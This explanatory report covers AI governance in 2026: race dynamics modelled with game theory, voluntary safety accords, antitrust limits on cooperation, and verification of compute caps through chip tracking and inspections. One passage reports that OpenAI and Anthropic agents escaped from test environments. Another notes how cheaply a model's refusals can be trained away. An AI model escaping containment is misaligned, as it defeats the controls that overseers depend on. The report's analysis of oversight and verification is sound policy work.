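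Developers can keep their experiments reversible for longer by releasing models in stages. Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer should widen access only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. It could begin with a few supervised users, watch what goes wrong, and withdraw the model if necessary. Z.ai did something like this when it initially limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so it has to learn what it needs to know before then.

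### A common minimum

One possible settlement is a common minimum, in which all developers and governments accept the same few rules against harms that spread across borders and each decides everything else for itself. Shared rules would apply where a single permissive system can hurt everyone, but systems could still differ where people suffer only if every system forbids something. The difficulty is deciding which harms the minimum should cover.

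Political speech seems to belong outside any minimum set of restrictions shared by all AI models. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and protected speech in the United States, so a worldwide rule would have to override one country's law. If the minimum included everything any government prohibits, the strictest censors would decide what people everywhere could read.

Yet political speech crosses borders, as the campaign against Takaichi did. A narrower rule could prohibit certain methods instead of opinions. The wider Chinese effort used thousands of fake accounts, forged documents and the impersonation of US officials, and governments with very different politics might agree to condemn these methods. They would still disagree about particular cases, because a government may describe a critical website run by exiles as foreign interference. A rule for AI models might also achieve little,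 because in the operations OpenAI studied, the popularity of the accounts posting AI-written material seemed to matter more than the use of AI. Social media companies may be better placed than AI developers to enforce a rule against deceptive methods.

A test based on borders also leaves out people harmed by their own government. Like Takaichi, dissidents inside China did not choose the systems that officials used against them. The laxest-system argument applies to them too, because it is about people who never agreed to the risk, wherever they live. But a minimum that covered repression at home would need the consent of governments that practise it.

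The case for inclusion in the minimum is strongest for dual-use biology, meaning research that could help either to cure people or to kill them. A pathogen can spread across borders, a single permissive model might give someone enough help to make one, and nobody can undo its release. The dispute is over how much of the surrounding knowledge to restrict. Experts have disagreed even about individual papers. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended withholding details from two studies of how bird flu could spread between mammals. Three months later it supported publishing revised versions of both, but one by a vote of only 12 to 6.

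A broad rule would make models refuse many legitimate questions about viruses. A famous laboratory could probably get special access, while a little-known one in a poor country might not. Gomes fears that restrictions will deepen this kind of inequality. A narrow rule might let an attacker assemble the dangerous information from answers that each seemed harmless. The trial that tested novices with mid-2025 models is too old to settle which rule is better.

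Autonomous weapons also pass the border test, since armies mostly use their weapons against people in other countries. A single developer's refusal is especially weak here because the customer is a well-funded government that can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic kept its prohibition. If other suppliers offer models that are about as good without that limit, the refusal prevents almost none of the harm.

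Most governments say they want some rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on them and three voted against. It is much less clear what the rules should forbid. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and to limit the rest. A ban on every weapon that fires without a human decision would also cover the guns that warships already use against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to respond.

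Requiring a human decision does not set a clear limit either, because an officer can approve targets too quickly to judge them. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" implies that existing law sets sufficient limits, which Anthropic disputed. Stricter limits would need the support of governments that buy these weapons, and each would want to know that its rivals had given up the weapons too.

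## Why rivals find it hard to agree on limits

Two governments can both prefer a world without a certain weapon and still build it, because each fears that the other will. AI developers that would each like more time for safety work have the same problem. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this problem with two simple games. They look almost identical but lead to different advice.

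### Two games

In both games, two rivals each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers in the table show how much a player values each outcome.

| Outcome for a player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| Race while the rival restrains | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

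In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who races scores 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival also races. Racing is the better choice either way, so both players race and score 2 each, although they would have scored 4 each if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because a player who believes the rival's promise still gains by breaking their own.

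The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In this game, a player does best by restraining if the rival restrains and by racing if the rival races. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so *p* must be above two thirds. A government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will restrain will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both restrain.

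Trust gets harder as the number of rivals grows. Suppose restraint fails if even one rival races, and each of four rivals has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all four hold back is then about 66 per cent (0.9⁴), which is too low to rely on.

Players can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) summarises the conditions: players must care enough about the future and be able to detect and punish cheating. In the example, suppose each player holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A player who cheats gains one point immediately and loses two in every later round. If the chance of another round is always at least one third, cheating brings no net gain on average. But a race to superintelligence might have no later round, because the winner might be able to overrule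 everyone else.

### Which game AI resembles

Whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how dangerous they think a race would be. If racing causes a disaster with probability *d*, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, the prisoner's dilemma payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 5(1 − *d*). When *d* is below 20 per cent, this is still more than the 4 each gets from joint restraint, so the rivals remain in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 20 per cent, they are in a stag hunt. At 40 per cent, racing alone is worth 3 and a joint race 1.2, so restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than about 55 per cent likely to restrain.

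One government that thinks the danger is low is enough to prevent restraint. If it puts the danger at 10 per cent, it will race whatever its rival does. Its rival may put the danger at 40 per cent, but will still do better by racing if it expects the first government to race.

In these numbers, losing the race is also no better than a disaster. If a rival's safe victory were worth 3 instead of 0, a player who put the danger at 40 per cent would choose restraint no matter what the rival did. A company might be able to accept a competitor's success, but a state that expects its rival to dominate it probably can't.

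American leaders talk about AI competition as if they faced different incentives. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Read the deal* that President Trump believes the AI race with China will have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". Asked about cooperation with China, he replied, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" On the same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed the technology's "very real risks", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company sometimes chose not to train a model. OpenAI had also paused some of its work that month without a promise that anyone else would stop. This suggests that its leaders did not think racing was always in their interest, though an eleven-day pause requires little sacrifice.

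### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a number *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

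A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill matters. If it is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilful one by taking fewer safety precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives:

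*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If the result is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety.

Teams that know only their own capability behave differently, because weak teams cut corners while strong ones can afford to be careful. If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to make overtaking unattractive to the runner-up. Its safety level is then its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the model gives the following chances of disaster:

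| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger usually rises with the number of teams and with how much they know, and it falls sharply when there is less enmity between them. With five uninformed teams, halving the level of enmity, *e*, cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

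Extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Developers in 2026 are closest to the model's public-capability case, in which they all know each other's capabilities, because rankings show roughly where each one stands. In the model, a developer with a small lead can take few safety precautions without losing it. Narrow gaps make it harder for one developer to dominate the others, but they also give the leader a reason to hurry.

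Information about rivals can increase danger or help build trust, depending on what they learn. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger can rise when teams know about one another's capability. In the stag hunt, rivals need to know whether the other will hold back before they can trust each other. A developer might therefore build trust without adding to the danger by revealing its safety practices and keeping its progress secret, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also interfere with building trust.

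The model assumes that one winner takes everything and that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so its percentages are not forecasts. It also leaves out agreements between teams, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use them to leave a dangerous equilibrium. They also recommend merging projects where possible.

### Whether regulation loses the race

Politicians and companies often use the race as an argument against regulation: a country that restricts its own developers will fall behind one that doesn't. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That May the US House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning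 the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false premises:

1. A country that drops its safety rules gains a lead that lasts.
2. The rules would have slowed its developers considerably.
3. Getting ahead in this way makes the country safer.

Abiri disputes the first premise, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by only months, which suggests that leads are short. But a short lead could be decisive if an intelligence explosion began during it. Abiri's reply is therefore strongest if AI progress stays fairly steady.

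The second reply is that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage invention. Abiri credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research cited here concerns environmental rules, and one review Abiri cites found that they generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is good evidence that regulation need not ruin an industry, but weaker evidence about a rule that makes a laboratory hold back a finished model for months, because such a rule is meant to cause delay.

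On the third premise, Abiri argues that deregulation gives adversaries better tools for information warfare, spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and encourages countries to deploy AGI they can't control. These dangers reduce the value of racing even for the country that wins. If they are large enough, the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and a government could adopt many safety rules out of self-interest without waiting for a treaty. The argument supports rules against leaks or accidents at home better than it supports a long pause, because a country that paused alone would still face whatever its rivals built.

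### The agreements of late 2026

Companies and governments made several commitments in the autumn of 2026. Only the European Union's AI Act, an older law, carries penalties.

| | Who takes part | What it involves | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No penalty |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | Criticism at most |
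| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Legal duties, including risk management for the most capable models | Fines or restricted market access |
| US–China talks | Two governments | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Nothing specified |
| UN Secretary-General's call | All countries, if they agree | A global framework within a year | Nothing yet |

On 29 September Trump signed the White House accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House lists under SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee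 should oversee the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord came together within days. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but their companies did not sign.

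The original text had no timetable. On 3 December the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and publish a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

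A company could meet every December deadline and still train the same models at the same speed. The companies agreed to check their controls, but the accord sets no common level of risk at which they must stop. This is much less restraint than the games describe, which helps explain why six competitors could accept the accord so quickly.

On 9 November, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta joined the White House accord instead, which Microsoft did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, so they have made more promises than some of their closest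 rivals.

The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, whether or not their governments approve. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents escaped from test environments. The investigations could show how far its powers under the EU's AI Act extend. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). If they are right, the Commission would have little power over a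 dangerous model before its release. The Act also excludes AI used solely for military or national security purposes, so it can't restrain an arms race between states.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and announced a dialogue on AI. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

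Each side can interpret an unwritten promise as it likes. A channel for officials to call each other about incidents is more modest but may be more useful. If an American model attacked Chinese computers by accident, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it. In a stag hunt, where each side benefits from restraint only if the other also holds back, such a call could keep one accident from destroying the trust they need.

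On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't compel any government to take part, though the UN can invite every country, including those that have no leading developers but would still suffer from a disaster. The framework would do little to slow a race if the United States and China stayed out, as they did from the Paris Call.

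### When talking to a rival may be illegal

Companies in a stag hunt would normally want to talk to each other, since each will hold back only if it expects the others to do so. In the United States, antitrust law makes some of these conversations risky. It forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually leave customers with less choice and higher prices. A joint promise to delay better AI models could look like this kind of agreement.

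On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, since each leader may have reached the same view alone. But even a weak lawsuit can lead a company's lawyers to advise its executives to avoid discussing a slowdown.

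A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court would not allow the defence that competition itself was dangerous. Companies that agreed to slow down for safety might face the same objection.

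Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work doesn't have to wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. Companies can usually share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour without agreeing to sell less, and any company is free to pause on its own. They are most likely to need legal protection for a joint slowdown, which is also the agreement that would do most to end a race.

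In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let the largest companies use safety as an excuse to divide the market or exclude smaller competitors. Guidance would carry less of this risk, though it might not stop customers from suing.

A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid much of the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government and not need a private agreement. It would also bind companies that refused to sign one. But American law can't directly restrain a laboratory in China, and Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI.

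### The case for voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. The White House accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, whereas a law can take years. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard when models change, and their staff often know more about the systems than legislators do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute that uses another name for the accord, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways, although some questions remain open.

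A voluntary standard can also prepare the way for a law. The accord mentions that governments may eventually turn its measures into laws or regulations, and by then companies and auditors would have learned which checks work. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied with it and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

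The public may also be able to enforce a promise indirectly. Customers, investors and employees can punish a company that breaks its word, and American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of this law, is directly linked to the accord because its chairman helps to lead the White House AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A company that falsely advertised a successful audit might therefore face a penalty, even though the accord itself contains none.

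Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the pact leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could hire an auditor and have it examine only easy questions. This freedom also makes promises hard to compare, because two companies could both report full compliance while one accepted far more risk than the other.

How much this matters depends on which game the companies are playing. In a stag hunt, even a weak promise can help by making each company more confident that the others will be careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company will keep a promise that costs little and abandon it once it becomes expensive. Hiring an auditor is cheap for a company of this size, so a better test will come when an auditor recommends delaying a profitable model and a competitor is about to release its own.

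## How limits could be verified and enforced

A government that agrees to limit its AI development will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. Auditors can examine a company that lets them in, but they cannot enter a foreign laboratory without that country's consent. A serious limit on AI therefore needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying. The limit researchers have worked out in most detail is a cap on the computing power used to train a model.

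### A cap on training

Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. More training generally produces a more capable model, and FLOP are easier to measure than capabilities or intentions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a computing threshold as an "initial filter", which identifies models that may be dangerous without showing that they are. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

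Some laws already use such thresholds. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law requires transparency and incident reports above 10²⁶. Neither law forbids training above its threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also ban further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ FLOP, because developers could otherwise build on existing models to avoid the limits on new ones. The United States and China would jointly oversee the agreement, and each could veto decisions.

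Proposed bans on large training runs differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, because of this uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have exceeded it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", sets its ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two other proposals set theirs at 10²⁷.

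Their draft also requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who wanted to break the cap sooner would need a bigger cluster or several small ones.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. The paper predicts that the search for hidden chips will fail first as sites get smaller.

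| Method | What it detects | What it misses | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centres | Sites that owners report honestly | Sites that owners leave out | No international register |
| Satellites and power records | Most sites above about 10 megawatts, and some smaller ones | Small or disguised sites | In use for other purposes |
| Tracking chips | New chips that go astray | Older chips and smuggled ones that stay offline | Nvidia has built the technology; no US law requires it yet |
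| Inspecting sites | Undeclared chips at the places visited | Places nobody suspects | No international AI inspectors |
| Checking computation | Forbidden training on monitored chips | Anything on other chips | Designs and research |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Projects of any size, if someone talks | Small, loyal teams | Spy agencies exist; a treaty programme does not |

A treaty would probably begin by having states declare their advanced AI chips, and inspectors could compare these declarations with sales records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. A state could therefore omit thousands of chips from its declaration without leaving an obvious gap.

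Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. A data centre a tenth as large can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They also warn that a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

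*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the necessary memory. Inspectors at these companies could count new chips before anyone could hide them.

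A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip must be within about 600 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away but never nearer. The test doesn't show what the chip is computing, and a disconnected chip doesn't answer. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that if many chips went silent at once, the silence would alert the authorities.

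Location checks are close to practical use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Nvidia had built the technology. In March 2026, a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require chip tracking. The chip makers' trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

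Inspectors who find a chip still need to know what it is used for, because the same chip can serve customers or train a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches a way to check. Devices called network taps record random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips. The operator declares what the chips were doing, and inspectors rerun some of that work on a machine they trust to see whether the results match the recorded data. If 1 per cent of the work were forbidden, 300 random samples would have a 95 per cent chance of including some of it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

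Tapping the link between a chip and its own memory would be very difficult because it carries terabytes of data per second. Tapping the slower connections between servers is easier but gives inspectors less information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a single device where a whole cluster connects to the outside world, but the design is still schematic. Until such tools work, inspectors would have to stay on site, and they could insist on switching off any machines whose work they couldn't verify.

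A secret project also needs people who could reveal it. If 50 people know about it and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within a year is 64 per cent. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 5 per cent. Whistleblower programmes would therefore reveal more about open societies than about closed ones, and a democracy might hesitate to rely on them when its rival is a dictatorship.

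### Many small sites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips exchange data constantly. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work independently for a while, then combine their results over ordinary internet connections. In Rahman's simulations, a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using only sites too small to require registration, though at a much higher cost. The largest published experiment of this kind used about a hundredth as much computation as the larger runs Rahman considers feasible, so the results for very large models are uncertain. Rahman expects chip tracking, whistleblowers and limits on memory to help most, and monitoring internet traffic to help little.

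Electricity use can reveal some of these sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, about the same as 20 American households. If the site has its own meter, a load like this stands out. Canadian experience suggests that power companies can find such sites. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that each used roughly as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared readings from different parts of its network and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

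A cluster inside a factory that already uses a lot of power is harder to notice, so inspectors would have to visit possible sites at random. If *k* out of *N* sites contain hidden chips and inspectors visit *n* of them, the chance that they miss all the chips is about (1 − *n*/*N*)*ᵏ*. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could each hide a 16-chip cluster and that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 130 such clusters. With 5,300 visits over two years, the chance of missing them all is about 5 per cent. The US workplace safety agency already carries out around 30,000 inspections a year.

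The same approach works much worse against smaller violations. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 such sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of success. Enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ would be harder still. Parshall's main figures also assume that inspectors never overlook chips at a site they visit and that they can trust the electricity data, which a government that secretly supported the project could falsify.

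*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the sceptic Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that nobody could realistically control all of it. If training across scattered locations keeps improving, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. For now, the extra cost of spreading out the training and the number of people involved give inspectors an advantage, at least against the largest projects.

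### Why a fixed cap weakens

*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for an effective cap: dangerous models must require large, monitored clusters, and models below the cap must remain safe. Small sites threaten the first condition, and better algorithms threaten both. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the same capability needs a third of the computing after one year and one twenty-seventh after three. At that rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the 10²⁴ cap after about 15 months. After three years, the 16-chip cluster that once needed five years to train a model at the cap could train an equally capable one in about ten weeks.

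Estimates of the rate vary widely. Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure from a 2024 study of language models, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after the main training contribute another factor of three, for a total of nine. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models that reached the same capability with different amounts of computing, and found yearly savings of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable.

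| Efficiency gain per year | Computing needed after three years | Time until a capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/8 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1/27 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1/216 | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1/1,000 | 2 years |

The last column matters because the draft treaty requires no approval or monitoring below 10²² FLOP. All these estimates date from 2024 and 2025, so they may be too low if AI has since sped up research on algorithms.

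A yearly average can also mislead, because a cap might work through several years of slow progress and then become much less effective after a single discovery. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to one change, the switch to the transformer design used in today's language models. It also finds much smaller gains in tiny training runs than in large ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress.

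Negotiators could keep lowering the cap, but inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller machines, and eventually home computers. To avoid this, the draft treaty would also restrict research. Larger training runs could use only approved techniques, and states would check on researchers through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That reasoning weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because states can't interview AI systems the way they interview human researchers.

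Stealing a model's weights gets around a training cap. The thief obtains the result of an enormous training run without performing one, so inspectors who count training operations would not detect the theft. The draft's limit on further training offers little protection, since removing a model's refusals takes far less than 10²³ FLOP. If a model were dangerous just to run, inspectors would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models. Scher and colleagues want a halt before such a model exists, partly because controls on chip use would be more invasive.

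### When the threat of punishment works

Verification discourages cheating only if the punishment outweighs the gain. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *L* the penalty and *G* the gain. If a cheat keeps the gain even after detection, the threat works when:

*p* × *L* > *G*

In Parshall's version, a cheat who is detected also loses the gain. The condition becomes *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, or *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40 (invented values), the chance of detection must exceed 25 per cent if a detected cheat keeps the gain and 20 per cent if the cheat loses it.

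If cheating could bring a decisive lead worth 1,000, even certain detection would not deter it in the first version, because the penalty is only 40. In the second, the chance of detection would have to exceed 96 per cent. A state with a decisive lead might also escape the penalty by ignoring sanctions or defeating the countries that imposed them.

Detection is useful only if inspectors find a secret project before it succeeds, so a verification system that is reliable over several years may still fail against a fast project. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding a secret project within two years, and the risk of discovery stays constant. If the project needs only six months, their chance of finding it in time falls to 53 per cent (1 − 0.05^¼).

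A state might also break the agreement openly. Arms-control specialists call the time it would then need to obtain the forbidden weapon its breakout time. The draft treaty lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI, but a state could use those chips to start training as soon as it expelled the inspectors. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they use today.

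Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests requiring states to give four months' notice before withdrawing from an agreement, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long. Finke expects that, unless states can switch off one another's AI hardware, the great powers will comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation is a weak restraint on a government that expects to dominate everyone else. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, let members disrupt the project that broke the limits, although members could abuse that power.

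### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals could also threaten sabotage without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. The argument runs as follows:

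1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Its rivals would therefore treat an attempt to build one as a threat to their survival.
3. They could detect the attempt before it succeeded.
4. They could stop it by secretly corrupting the training, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres.
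5. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying, so it holds back.

Ordinary deterrence threatens a punishment that the winner of an AI race could ignore. MAIM addresses this weakness by using sabotage to prevent anyone from winning. But it depends heavily on the third and fourth premises.

Rivals need a clear red line, and as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out, they also need to be able to monitor whether anyone crosses it. A ban on very large data centres would be easy to monitor but would stop a great deal of ordinary business. A ban on superintelligence would target the actual danger, but an outsider could hardly tell when a laboratory was about to cross the line, because companies improve their models continuously and no particular training run is recognisable as a bid for supremacy.

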